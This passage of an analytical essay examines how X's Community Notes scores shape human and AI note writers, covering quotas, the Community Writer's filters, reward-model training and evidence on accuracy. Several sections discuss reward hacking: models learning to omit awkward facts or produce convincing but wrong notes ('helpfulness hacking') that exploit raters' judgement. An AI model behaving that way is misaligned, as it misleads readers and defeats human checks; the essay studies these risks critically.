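The purpose of the vote can be a reason to prefer one rule. If bus users and drivers each had to ratify the result, like two parties to a contract, maximin would be suitable, because most of group B would vote down the permanent lane despite its 82 supporters. If the town is choosing a date for its summer fair, total support is more sensible, since it is hard to see why a small group should have extra influence. If the council only wants to learn what residents think, it doesn't need a single winner and would learn more from a proportional list.

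Proportionality can also be used to test lists chosen in other ways. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) use it to audit the questions put to experts at citizens' assemblies and similar events. Participants propose questions, but experts have time to answer only a few, and the audit measures how well the chosen ones represent everyone's interests.

When the purpose doesn't determine which rule to use, the council can compare how far each option falls short under the other rules. The permanent lane's lowest group share is 26 percentage points below the trial's, and the trial has 16 fewer supporters than the permanent lane. The rush-hour lane has two fewer supporters than the permanent lane, and its lowest group share is nine points below the trial's. The rush-hour lane is therefore the safest choice for a council that doesn't know which rule to trust, though its first place in group-informed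 consensus depends on how voters are divided into groups.

A statement that wins under several rules is better supported than one that wins under a single rule, because its victory doesn't depend on one debatable choice of rule. But the number of rules a statement wins under is a crude measure, since some rules are very similar. For example, if people could only accept or reject each statement, the Schulze method would always agree with total support, because the statement with more supporters would win every head-to-head contest. All the rules also use the same votes. If many drivers had accepted the rush-hour lane because they thought it would operate only in the mornings, every rule would have counted their votes as support for a lane that also operates in the evenings.

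## How the criterion shapes what people and models write

The bus-lane example kept the statements fixed and changed only the rule. In practice, the people and programs that write the statements often have access to the rule, and many are rewarded for a high score.

### What note writers stand to gain

Community Notes contributors must earn the right to write notes, and according to Alimohammadi and colleagues, X withdraws it when at least three of a writer's five most recent notes have ended up Not Helpful. At first only newcomers had to earn the right, but X later extended the requirement to everyone. According to the announcement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, this requirement led to a large rise in average note quality.

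X gives "top writer" status to contributors whose Helpful notes outnumber their Not Helpful ones by at least ten and by at least 4% of all the notes they have written. It prioritizes their notes when asking contributors for ratings, and shows them which posts users want corrected. Miller and colleagues report that only 3.5% of the human writers active in June 2026 had this status.

Writers can easily work out what raters like. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of four years of research, reports that notes citing a source are 2.33 times as likely to become Helpful. Notes with emotional language or sources that seem politically biased get lower ratings. These differences between notes don't show that any writer changed style to get a better score.

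Alimohammadi and colleagues found that after X tied writing rights to ratings in September 2022, the average size of a note's viewpoint factor fell from 0.451 to 0.408, so notes moved slightly towards the centre. Controversial subjects' share of newly noted posts also fell by 3.4 percentage points. Writers had a reason to move away from these subjects, because the share of posts whose first note became Helpful rose less on them (from 6.1% to 12.6%) than on others (from 6.2% to 19.9%).

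This evidence is weak. X relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time, the news changes from month to month, and Alimohammadi and colleagues call the topic comparisons descriptive. The software also infers a note's factor from its ratings, so the factors would shrink if raters became less partisan, even if writers changed nothing.

Notes can also drift towards raters' tastes because unsuccessful writers leave. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that 63% of people who started writing in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. Authors whose notes never appeared were less likely to continue. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that most authors see the majority of their notes fail, so most are at risk of leaving. Selection also complicates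 comparisons between groups of writers. *Request a Note* (2025) found that top writers' notes on posts with several user requests were more helpful and less polarized than other notes on such posts. They may have learned what raters like, or they may have written that way from the start.

Evidence from vaccine posts suggests that volunteers don't choose what to write notes on solely by how likely a note is to be rated Helpful. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, asked 382 Americans how hard it would be to check the claims in 2,250 posts from before X allowed AI note writers. Only 5.0% of the posts judged hardest to check received a Helpful note, compared with 9.3% of the easiest, yet people proposed just as many notes on the hard claims. The difference came from raters. A post's best-supported note got nearly 25 fewer ratings on the hardest claims than on the easiest,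 with no sign that more people were voting against it. The difficulty scores are rough, because the two people who judged each post often disagreed, but random error of that kind usually hides a pattern rather than creating one.

### Writing for the other side on Polis

In first-hand accounts of Taiwan's Uber conversation, participants adapted what they wrote much more openly. Audrey Tang, who took the results into talks with Uber and taxi drivers and later became Taiwan's digital minister, recalls that a scoreboard showed the statements that best connected the two camps, and that participants competed to build "longer and longer bridges". They had a strong reason to, because the organizers had promised in advance that only ideas that bridged the divide would be considered for national law, as Tang explains elsewhere. In another account, Tang says a statement needed 85% approval across the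 groups to reach ministers.

MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes the same process. The camp against Uber was about twice as large as the camp for it. Both camps began to post statements on subjects everyone cared about, such as rider safety and insurance, and refined them to win more votes. The conversation ended with seven statements that nearly everyone approved.

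These accounts show that the organizers set up the incentive and believed it worked, but not how much it changed what people wrote, since nobody ran the same conversation without a scoreboard. *A Strong Democracy Is a Digital Democracy*, by Taiwan's digital-government office PDIS, is more cautious and says that people "ideally" have an incentive to attract more supporters.

The common ground may also have existed before anyone competed for it. *Sorting a Public?* traced the Uber statements in the order they appeared and found more nuanced positions than the two camps suggest. This is consistent with Tang's account, in which the winning proposals were reasonable ideas that social media had buried. The organizers had also chosen the question to make agreement more likely. They asked how people felt about drivers without a professional licence picking up strangers, instead of asking about the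 merits of the "sharing economy", which Tang thinks would have led nowhere.

### Fair persuasion and pleasing the score

Writing for people who disagree with you can make a text better or worse. Suppose a post claims that a new law abolishes housing benefit, when the law cuts it by 10%. A volunteer's first note calls the post "another lie", gives the correct figure, and links to a political party's website. Raters who like the post's author reject the note.

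The volunteer removes the insult and links to the law itself. Both changes help readers of any political view, and the note's rating rises. The volunteer then notices that supporters of the law dislike any mention of the cut, and shortens the note to "The law does not abolish housing benefit". The rating rises again. The note is still true, but it now leaves readers thinking the benefit is unchanged.

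The ratings improved after every edit, so they don't show which edits made the note fairer and which one made it less informative. Comparing the facts in each version would. By that standard, most of what is known about successful notes is reassuring, because a calm tone and neutral sources don't leave the reader less informed. Dropping a subject is more worrying because the reader no longer learns about it.

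A Taiwanese petition to punish drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse by caning shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. More than 10,000 people voted on it through Join, a government platform that uses Polis. They split into supporters, opponents and a third camp that thought caning too mild. MIT Technology Review reports that the consensus statements didn't mention caning and dealt with prevention, such as fitting alcohol locks to cars. The magazine interprets this to mean that people realized they had been asking the wrong question. That may be right, but no statement about caning could have scored well with all three camps, so the subject would have dropped off the top of the list even if nobody had changed their mind.

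### How AI writers earn their quota

AI programs propose notes through a public interface, the AI Note Writer API, and X ties explicit rewards to the score. To enter, a program submits 50 test notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an automatic abuse check. A model trained on past ratings also predicts whether people will find that a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the test notes must score above the 20th percentile of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

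The test is fairly easy to pass. Of the 65 accounts that started it, only five failed the prediction check, and 32 went on to publish notes for rating. The test also checks that a link works but not that the linked page supports the note.

After that, a program's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes

X uses the better of two figures, one for the last 100 notes and one for the last 14 days. The 14-day figure leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that X doesn't penalize programs for writing about posts few people see.

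| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 16% | 260 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

A separate rule limits sudden increases, and a run of Not Helpful verdicts cuts the quota to five or two notes a day. The standard is demanding. Among human-written notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are Helpful and 9.0% are Not Helpful. A program with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could submit only five notes a day.

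Now suppose a program finds two kinds of misleading posts. Out of every 100, 60 are easy cases, such as old photographs presented as new, and 25% of its notes on them are rated Helpful. The other 40 concern contested political claims, and 2.5% of its notes on those are rated Helpful. Raters leave all the other notes undecided.

| | Notes on all the posts | Notes on easy posts only |
|---|---|---|
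| Helpful notes per 100 | 15 + 1 = 16 | 25 |
| Hit rate | 16% | 25% |
| Daily quota | 260 | 500 |
| Helpful notes per day | about 42 | 125 |
| Helpful notes per day on contested posts | 2.6 | 0 |

The program nearly doubles its quota and triples its output of Helpful notes by abandoning contested claims, but none of its notes improves.

Two features of the rule weaken this incentive. The program gains only if it has more easy posts than its quota lets it cover. If it finds only 156 easy posts a day, a quota of 260 covers them all, and the program loses nothing by using the other 104 notes on contested posts. The reward also stops growing once the hit rate reaches 20%. A program with plenty of easy posts could write 389 notes on them and 111 on contested posts, keep its hit rate at 20%, and cover more contested posts than it did with the smaller quota. The rule therefore limits the share of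 contested posts that a program can take on, but not necessarily their number.

### Whether the example matches real notes

Success rates do differ by subject. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures for late 2024, notes about scams became Helpful almost six times as often as notes about elections. The tenfold gap in the example exaggerates this difference.

X's rule is harsher on contested claims than on obscure ones. If raters ignore a note, as they often did with notes on the hard vaccine claims, it may get fewer than ten ratings and be left out of the 14-day hit rate, but a note that gets hundreds of ratings split along political lines counts in full.

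This evidence doesn't show that AI writers avoid politics. Miller and colleagues find AI notes on all ten subjects they examined, but they don't compare how often programs try to write notes on contested and uncontested posts. Quotas may also have had little effect on programs' behaviour, since most designers presumably want their notes to appear anyway.

A quota based on hit rate does little to reward a program for finding a better note when the existing one has failed. The designers of Community Notes could reply that the quota works as intended. In the interview with Baxter and colleagues, Keith Coleman says the system should cover the posts for which a note could be written that people who disagree would find helpful. If no such note is possible, a program that moves on to another post saves everyone's time. But a history of failure doesn't prove that none is possible, and Jay Baxter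 says in the same interview that a better note might still succeed.

### The Community Writer

X's own program, the Community Writer, works under the same quotas as its competitors. In June 2026, its largest feed contained every post that at least one user had questioned, for instance by asking X's chatbot Grok whether it was true. The program narrowed these down as follows.

| Stage | What decides | Posts remaining |
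|---|---|---|
| Feed | Signs of doubt from users | 682,889 |
| Selection | Predicted chance that the post will get a Helpful note | 116,649 |
| Drafting | Two writing models, which can decline if a post needs no note or they find no good source | 76,787 |
| Filtering | Mainly the draft's predicted helpfulness and its resemblance to recent failures | 8,981 |
| Rating | Human contributors | 946 |

The program then checks incoming ratings every 60 seconds to decide which published notes to delete. Deleted notes still count in the hit rate's denominator, but a note deleted before a Not Helpful verdict adds zero to the numerator instead of subtracting one. Early deletion therefore protects the quota.

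One filter checks evidence instead of relying on predicted approval. It compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the note's sources. If a note claims that a picture comes from an earlier event, the source must contain exactly that picture. This check could improve accuracy even if raters never noticed.

The selection model learned from posts labelled by whether they had received a Helpful note. If accurate notes on a post failed because raters were divided, the post gets the same label as one that needed no correction. The model learns to skip both kinds of post because its training data doesn't distinguish them.

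Miller and colleagues measure one loss from selection. The largest feed included 73.4% of the posts on which people had written a Helpful note, and selection reduced that share to 55.8%. The model discarded about a quarter of the posts in the feed where a human had shown that a successful note was possible. The measure excludes posts where every note failed.

### What the Community Writer's results establish

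The program's makers claim that it adds notes quickly, uses raters' time well and produces good notes. Its large share of the notes with Helpful status is evidence that it supplies many such notes, but not that they are good, because predictions of that status guided its work.

Speed is less closely tied to the criterion, since notes could have pleased raters and still arrived late. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note, the program's came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. Speed matters because a correction does more good while people are still sharing the post.

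The program also used only 22% of all ratings. A rating on one of its notes had a 29% chance of contributing to a Helpful note, compared with 17% for notes by top human writers. Part of this advantage comes from deleting weak notes before they collect many ratings, which saves volunteers' time. But once a note is deleted, nobody learns whether later raters would have overruled the first few, and the developers can only estimate such mistakes from older notes that were not deleted.

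The strongest argument for AI writers is that they write notes for posts that would otherwise have none. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note, found it good enough and chose not to write their own. That may be true for some posts. For others, the AI's contribution would be larger if nobody would have written a note anyway, and smaller if somebody would have written one an hour later.

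A rough calculation suggests that AI notes mostly added to the number of Helpful notes rather than replacing human ones. Between September 2025, just before the first AI writer, and September 2026, the daily number of Helpful notes grew by 86%, or from 100 to 186 on an indexed scale. If the Community Writer still supplied 52% of them, as it had in June, it accounted for about 97, leaving 89 for all other writers, including other AI programs. On these figures, human output fell by at least a tenth, but AI notes added far more than that. The calculation can't establish whether AI caused the fall, since writers had been leaving for years.

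Miller and colleagues also rightly stress that people still decide which notes appear, since no prediction can put a note on X without human ratings. But raters can only judge the notes that reach them, and the filters discarded the drafts for 88% of the posts that had one. The Habermas Machine also discards most of its drafts before participants see them. Its participants can't submit a statement of their own, whereas anyone with writing rights on X can add a missing note. Human control over which notes appear therefore depends partly on people continuing to write them.

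### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which let people influence AI notes before they are final. When a top writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes, and the system decides whether to publish a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions produced for 10,600 posts by early May.

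About 40% of the suggestions disputed a claim, and 21% argued about whether the post needed a note. The system adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticized a source and 31.3% of editorial ones, but only 1.2% of value judgements and 4% of protests against AI-written notes. It also adopted suggestions more often when they asked for concrete changes or offered evidence that others could check. This pattern is encouraging, since a program designed only to please its critics would not obviously favor checkable suggestions. However, a language model chooses which suggestions to adopt, so people's influence on the text depends on which of their objections it accepts.

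De and colleagues measured improvement by the note intercept, the same score that X uses to select notes. Final versions scored higher than first drafts on average, and notes with more revisions gained more. Adopting a challenge to a claim was associated with a rise of 0.085, and adopting a formatting change with a rise of 0.081. Added context and better sources had no statistically significant effect, and neither did whether the suggestion was verifiable. With only 285 revisions to analyse, the study could easily have missed moderate effects, but its results give no reason to treat the score as a measure of how well a note is supported.

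Some of the measured improvement may not be real. The system is most likely to revise notes that raters have rejected, so revised notes tend to start with low scores, and some of those scores are low by chance. The intercept also moves towards zero when a note has fewer ratings. Suppose each rating of a poor note contributes −0.3 after the usual adjustments, and the penalty is 2. Twenty ratings give an intercept of −6/22, or −0.27. If the next version has identical text but only five ratings, its intercept is −1.5/7, or −0.21. The score has risen by 0.06 although nobody's opinion has changed. The raters also change between versions, since only 40.9% of those who rated a first version returned to rate the second.

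De and colleagues also compared the best-scoring version of each note with the first, but the highest of several noisy scores would usually be higher than the first by chance.

Only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. A shortage of raters is one likely reason. The median Collaborative Note had five raters, even counting all its versions together, and a note generally needs about ten ratings to become Helpful. But 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note, so the low success rate may also reflect harder posts. A system that rewarded only the share of notes that become Helpful would probably abandon most of these posts.

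### Training models on community feedback

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose to build raters' judgements into the writing model itself. Three of them work on Community Notes at X. Their method, reinforcement learning from community feedback, has four steps:

1. A reward model learns to predict how different types of users would rate a note.
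2. The system combines these predicted ratings into an expected note intercept.
3. A language model writes notes and receives the expected intercept as its reward.
4. Training makes the kinds of notes that earned high rewards more likely.

The Community Writer already includes a model trained on what raters had found helpful, although Miller and colleagues don't specify its reward.

X shows any note whose intercept reaches 0.40, but training a model on the intercept continues to favour higher scores above that line. In the simplified model, the intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus a general mean of 0.2. A note that includes an awkward but relevant fact might average 0.9 on one side and 0.5 on the other, for an intercept of 0.50. Without that fact, it might average 0.75 on both sides, for an intercept of 0.55. X would show either version, but a model trained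 to maximize the score would learn to leave the fact out.

Li and colleagues warn of a similar danger, that models could settle on a single bland style that offends nobody. They say that maximizing only the predicted score would produce this result, and suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or take a different approach to the research. This might keep the writing varied, but a novel note can omit the awkward fact just as easily.

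Li and colleagues call another risk "helpfulness hacking". A model might learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong, and as models improve, they could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. They also worry that people will stop writing notes if AI notes dominate, and that raters won't keep up with the volume. The Community Writer's filters and deletions are partly a response to the volume, but they rely on the same predictions of approval.

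Li and colleagues' main defence is that trust in Community Notes comes from the people who evaluate notes, so it matters less who drafts them. Human and AI notes would compete in one pool, and only people would rate them. This protects users from notes that a broad range of raters dislike. It protects them much less from helpfulness hacking, because the model is trained to satisfy the raters' judgement, which is also the final check. A model that learns to exploit a weakness in that judgement will pass.

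The proposal therefore includes help for raters. One AI system would argue against a note, looking for misused sources and contrary evidence, another would defend it, and the rater would decide between them. If this worked, raters would notice more errors, making their ratings a better training signal and a better check. Researchers would have to measure success by how many wrong notes raters caught, because more agreement among raters could also mean that the AI debaters had persuaded them all of the same mistake.

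## Whether notes rated helpful are accurate and useful

Raters decide which notes X shows, and AI note writers learn from what raters approve, so ratings alone cannot reveal a mistake that most raters share. Researchers have therefore studied what readers believe after seeing a note, how far the post then spreads, and whether experts consider the note's facts accurate.

### What readers believed

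Wojcik and colleagues ran the first test during the pilot. They recruited Twitter users from outside the pilot and showed them posts that contributors had flagged as misleading. A random subset of these users also saw a note. Both groups then said whether they agreed with a sentence summarizing the post's main claim.

In an April 2022 test of 46 notes, people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the claim than people who did not. Among those who saw a note, 44% strongly disagreed with the claim, compared with 29% of those who did not. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

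An earlier wave in December 2021 found a larger effect, 41%. But the team used that wave to choose between algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck, like the highest of the 16 forecasts in the town council example. The April figure is the better estimate because it comes from new notes. The December wave is still informative about the old head count, since notes with at least 84% helpful ratings reduced agreement by 22%, no more than the average note in the test.

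Readers' agreement with a post's claim is independent of the note's ratings, but it measures persuasion. A well-written false note on an accurate post would also have reduced agreement with the post. Notes made no significant difference when Wojcik and colleagues asked whether the post was accurate instead of whether people agreed with its claim. They suspect that some readers accept the correction but still feel that the post speaks to a larger truth.

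### How far the posts spread

In a 2022 experiment on its live service, Twitter also showed notes to some users and not to others. Those who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts. This is good evidence of how notes affect individuals' behavior, but it doesn't measure the effect on a post's total spread, because each repost exposes other people who may repost it in turn.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimated the total effect of displaying a note. They tracked 40,074 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,753 received a Helpful note. For each post with a Helpful note, they built a weighted average of several posts without a displayed note, whose views, likes, replies and reposts had followed the same course until the note appeared. They used the average's later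 course to estimate what would have happened without the note.

| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −45.7% | −11.4% |
| Likes | −43.5% | −13.0% |
| Replies | −22.9% | −7.3% |
| Views | −14.0% | −5.7% |

The two columns differ because notes arrive late. Dividing 11.4 by 45.7 gives 0.25, so only a quarter of the reposts a post would have received were still to come when its note appeared. Notes also shortened the chains in which one person reposts from another, by more than the drop in reposts would explain.

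The study's main weakness is its comparison posts. Contributors had proposed notes on them, but none had reached Helpful status, so these posts may have been less clearly false or more divisive than the posts with Helpful notes. Matching on past engagement can't fully correct for that. To check whether noted posts were already losing momentum, the team treated each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour.

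*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies, including one by Chuai and colleagues, which found that authors delete posts more often once a note appears. Deletion stops a post completely, but it is a poor sign that the note was right, because an author may delete a post to admit a mistake or just to escape ridicule.

Neither result shows that the program has greatly reduced misinformation on X as a whole. Laprevotte (2026) reports in *Needs More Ratings* that another study by Chuai's team, which used the program's gradual roll-out to look for an overall effect, found only limited reductions in engagement. Delay is one likely reason. In a case study of false claims about two hurricanes in 2024, ISD, a disinformation research group, found that notes took an average of 46 hours to become visible and that only 10% of the widely seen claims it sampled ever got a visible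 note.

More recent data show the same problem. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied 29,294 posts that people had asked X's chatbot Grok to verify in January and February 2026. X eventually displayed notes on 968 of them, but only 55 had a visible note before the first person asked Grok. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after the question, while Grok typically answered within about a minute.

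### What experts found

The best-known accuracy check of X's Community Notes is a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* by Allen and colleagues. They drew a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022, and their reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate, as ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports. About 93% of the notes cited sources of high or moderate credibility.

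This is a proper outside standard, because the reviewers judged the facts and could have found many errors. With 205 notes, sampling error leaves a range of roughly 94% to 99%. The larger uncertainty is whether the result holds for other subjects and later years. Vaccines have authoritative sources and broad medical agreement, which many political disputes lack, and people wrote all the notes in the sample.

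Even a perfect accuracy check of displayed notes would miss accurate notes that never won support from both sides. It also would not show whether the score separated accurate notes from inaccurate ones. Suppose contributors propose 1,000 notes and X displays 100, of which 97 are accurate. The next table compares two possibilities for the 900 hidden notes.

| | Half of the hidden notes are accurate | 90% of the hidden notes are accurate |
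|---|---|---|
| Accurate notes that stay hidden | 450 | 810 |
| Chance that X displays an accurate note | 17.7% | 10.7% |
| Chance that X displays an inaccurate note | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| Factor by which display multiplies the odds of accuracy | 27 | 3.3 |

In the first case, the score is an excellent filter. In the second, contributors rarely write anything false, so the score adds little, and it hides 810 accurate notes. An expert who reads only the displayed notes would report 97% accuracy in both cases.

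Wack and Warren's data allow a rough test of the filter on many subjects. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts, classifying about half as true. Contributors had written notes calling the post misleading on 25.4% of those classified as false and 10.0% of those classified as true. Among posts with such a note, X displayed one on 27.5% of the false posts and 15.5% of the true ones. Contributors' choice of posts therefore multiplied the odds that a post was false by about 2.5, and the ratings multiplied them by only another 1.8.

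The figure of 1.8 could be too low or too high. It could be too low because Grok makes mistakes, which would hide some of the filter's accuracy. In an earlier test by Renault and colleagues, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of posts, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Some notes on "true" posts were also legitimate, since 37.4% of those on display added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. The figure could be too high because Grok's answers were public. Contributors could have read them before writing or rating a note, which would make the two sources agree more than they would independently. The data cast doubt on the idea that Helpful status is a powerful test of truth, but they do not establish how weak it is.

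### How many accurate notes never appear

Other estimates of the share of proposed notes that become visible are close to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* puts it at 10.9%, and a study that Fortune (2025) covered puts it below 10%. The proposed notes include some that are wrong, irrelevant or duplicates, which X should not display, yet news reports often present such figures as a failure rate.

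Wack and Warren found that 72.5% of the posts that Grok judged false, and that had a note calling them misleading, displayed no note. Before the 2024 US election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that accurate notes were not displayed on 209 of 283 misleading election posts, or 74% (Fortune, 2024). The figures are similar partly by coincidence, because the two studies cover different subjects and the campaign group assessed the notes, while Wack and Warren assessed only the posts. A note on a false post can itself be wrong. Neither sample is typical of X, but both suggest that X fails to display a note on most of the false posts for which contributors have written one.

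The losses vary by subject. The last column below divides the share of posts displaying a note by the share with any proposed note.

| Subject | Posts with any note | Posts displaying a note | Displayed, as a share of posts with a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and government | 20.2% | 2.7% | 13% |
| Sports | 11.3% | 1.9% | 17% |
| War and geopolitics | 15.5% | 3.0% | 19% |
| Health and medicine | 21.7% | 4.7% | 22% |
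| Technology and AI | 15.2% | 5.1% | 34% |

Political posts attract many notes, but few of them are displayed. This is not simply because political posts needed fewer corrections, since Grok judged 50–56% of the posts true in each of these subjects. The table is rough because "any note" includes notes that defend the post, and the sports row is based on only about 20 displayed notes. Still, it fits Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that election notes succeed far less often than notes about scams.

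Notes can stay hidden because too few people rate them, as well as because raters disagree. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met X's other main conditions but scored too low. For 178,783 of them, about a third, the average support per rating was already sufficient, and the score was low only because the notes had too few ratings. Most of these notes will probably never get more, since 68.8% of those at least 180 days old had received no ratings from qualified raters after the third day.

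To find out whether such notes deserve to appear, Laprevotte devised a rule that displays a note if its support is stronger, by several measures, than that of at least five notes that X had displayed. Applied to notes from November 2025 to August 2026, the rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X displayed. Laprevotte then looked at ratings from randomly invited users, which the rule had not used. These users rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the notes that X displayed. So X could show about 39% more notes with a modest loss in approval. However, nobody checked the facts in the added notes, so the check still relied on users' approval, which it was supposed to avoid.

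Other notes may fail because of their wording. *Supernotes* used AI to merge several undecided notes on a post into one, and picked the version with the highest predicted helpfulness. In a test on 100 posts, participants preferred the merged note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time. This suggests that some hidden notes contain useful facts but are worded in a way that puts off half of the raters, although the comparison favored a system built to please raters.

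Under its rules, X also never displays notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, however good their ratings. The program therefore doesn't help readers who doubt a true post. Wack and Warren's sample includes 2,981 of these notes, which raters called helpful more often than notes that criticized posts (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%).

Better scoring could supply only some of the missing notes, because contributors wrote no critical note on three quarters of the posts that Grok judged false.

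### AI notes and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It proposed 1,614 notes. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

Of the AI's notes, 13.07% reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes, but the AI was at a disadvantage. X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI often started late. On posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the scoring model keeps scores low for notes with few ratings.

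Li and Bakker therefore kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, and recalculated the scores. The AI notes now averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. This difference was statistically significant but small, and the difference in the share of notes reaching Helpful status was not significant.

This comparison removes several confounds, because the notes address the same posts, the same people rate them, and every note on a post has the same number of ratings. Other confounds remain. A later note can draw on more information, and a rater who has just read one note may judge the next differently. X also labels AI notes, so raters knew which ones a machine had written. And people who rate every note on a post may have unusual tastes, although Li and Bakker found that their leniency and political leanings were close to those of other raters.

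The AI's advantage was also less consistent across political groups than the headline result suggests. On a scale from 0 to 1, Li and Bakker estimate it at about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. When the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time.

Comparisons across different posts can give the opposite result. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 18.0% of all AI notes became Helpful between September 2025 and March 2026, twice the human rate of 8.9%. People write notes on many posts that AI writers either decline or never see, so these figures reflect the choice of posts as much as the quality of the writing.

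All of these results measure helpfulness, so AI notes could have scored higher because they were more accurate or because they sounded more neutral. Li and Bakker's data somewhat support the second explanation. Raters who disliked a note were less likely to call it biased or argumentative if an AI had written it (15.4% against 22.3%), but about equally likely to call it incorrect (24.0% against 22.6%). Raters also more often called AI notes unnecessary, because the program sometimes corrected jokes and opinions.

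For one measure independent of the ratings, Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, a directory that grades news sources. The AI's sources scored higher for factual reporting, averaging 3.48 out of 5 compared with 3.21 for the human writers' sources. However, the directory covered only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human writers' links, and a note can still misrepresent a reputable source.

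### Whether the score measures agreement across viewpoints

Defenders of Community Notes could answer that the score was meant to measure only agreement between people who normally disagree, not truth. They would also need evidence that it measures such agreement, because the scoring model infers raters' viewpoints only from their ratings.

The early surveys, in which respondents reported their party, provide some evidence that the bridging algorithm found notes with broader appeal. In December 2021, the notes it chose scored higher for helpfulness than notes chosen by other methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. A partisan divide remained in April 2022, when nearly 80% of Democrats but just under half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

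In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation. They invented raters with known viewpoints and notes with known helpfulness, then ran X's published code on the resulting ratings. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm missed 1.3% of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it missed 30–40% in the basic case and more than 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. When the notes were strongly polarized, almost 80% of those it displayed were unhelpful.

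The simulation also included raters who deliberately voted down helpful notes. A coordinated minority of 5–20%, depending on how biased the other raters were, could keep nearly all of its target notes hidden. Nobody knows whether X has that many. The exact error rates depend on the simulated population, and the researchers assigned each note's helpfulness as a number. But apart from the raters who deliberately voted down helpful notes, the simulated raters behaved as the scoring model assumes. Real raters disagree in more complicated ways, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) says researchers have paid less attention to whether a single dimension is enough to describe them.

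Coordinated accounts might also make it look as if raters agree when they don't. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, found that up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes could be lifted over the display threshold with fewer than ten ratings. "Lower-quality" here means a score below the median, so the group may include some decent notes. None of the notes that scored low enough to count as Not Helpful could be lifted with so few ratings.

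The result applies only to the core scoring model, on data from January 2025. X deployed its check against invited users' ratings as part of the study. X also looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. A note that appears publicly attracts new ratings, which can remove it again. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes.

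Rules that guard against false agreement also make it harder for good notes to appear. In tests of Laprevotte's more generous rule, one established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, compared with 24.4% under X's current rules. But five accounts could promote 17.7% of the notes they targeted, up from 4.0%.

### Which claims have independent support

The best-supported claim is that displayed notes reduce sharing. Twitter's randomized experiment and the outside study by Slaughter and colleagues used different methods, and both found a substantial effect. Randomized evidence also supports the claim that notes change what people believe about a specific statement, but it comes from the company's own researchers and from a single country before the worldwide launch.

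The evidence that notes are accurate is strong, but only for a narrow range of notes. Experts found vaccine notes from 2022 and 2023 almost entirely accurate (97%), and Laprevotte cites other research in which professional fact-checkers agreed with the pilot's notes far more often than not. The 97% figure doesn't measure the accuracy of political notes or notes written by AI.

There is much weaker evidence that the score separates true notes from false ones, and the evidence suggests that the program does not catch most of the misinformation its contributors identify. Readers have some reason to trust a note they see on X, but they can infer almost nothing about a post that has no note, because contributors may have written an accurate correction that too few people rated or that one side disliked.

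## How to design a test the system could fail

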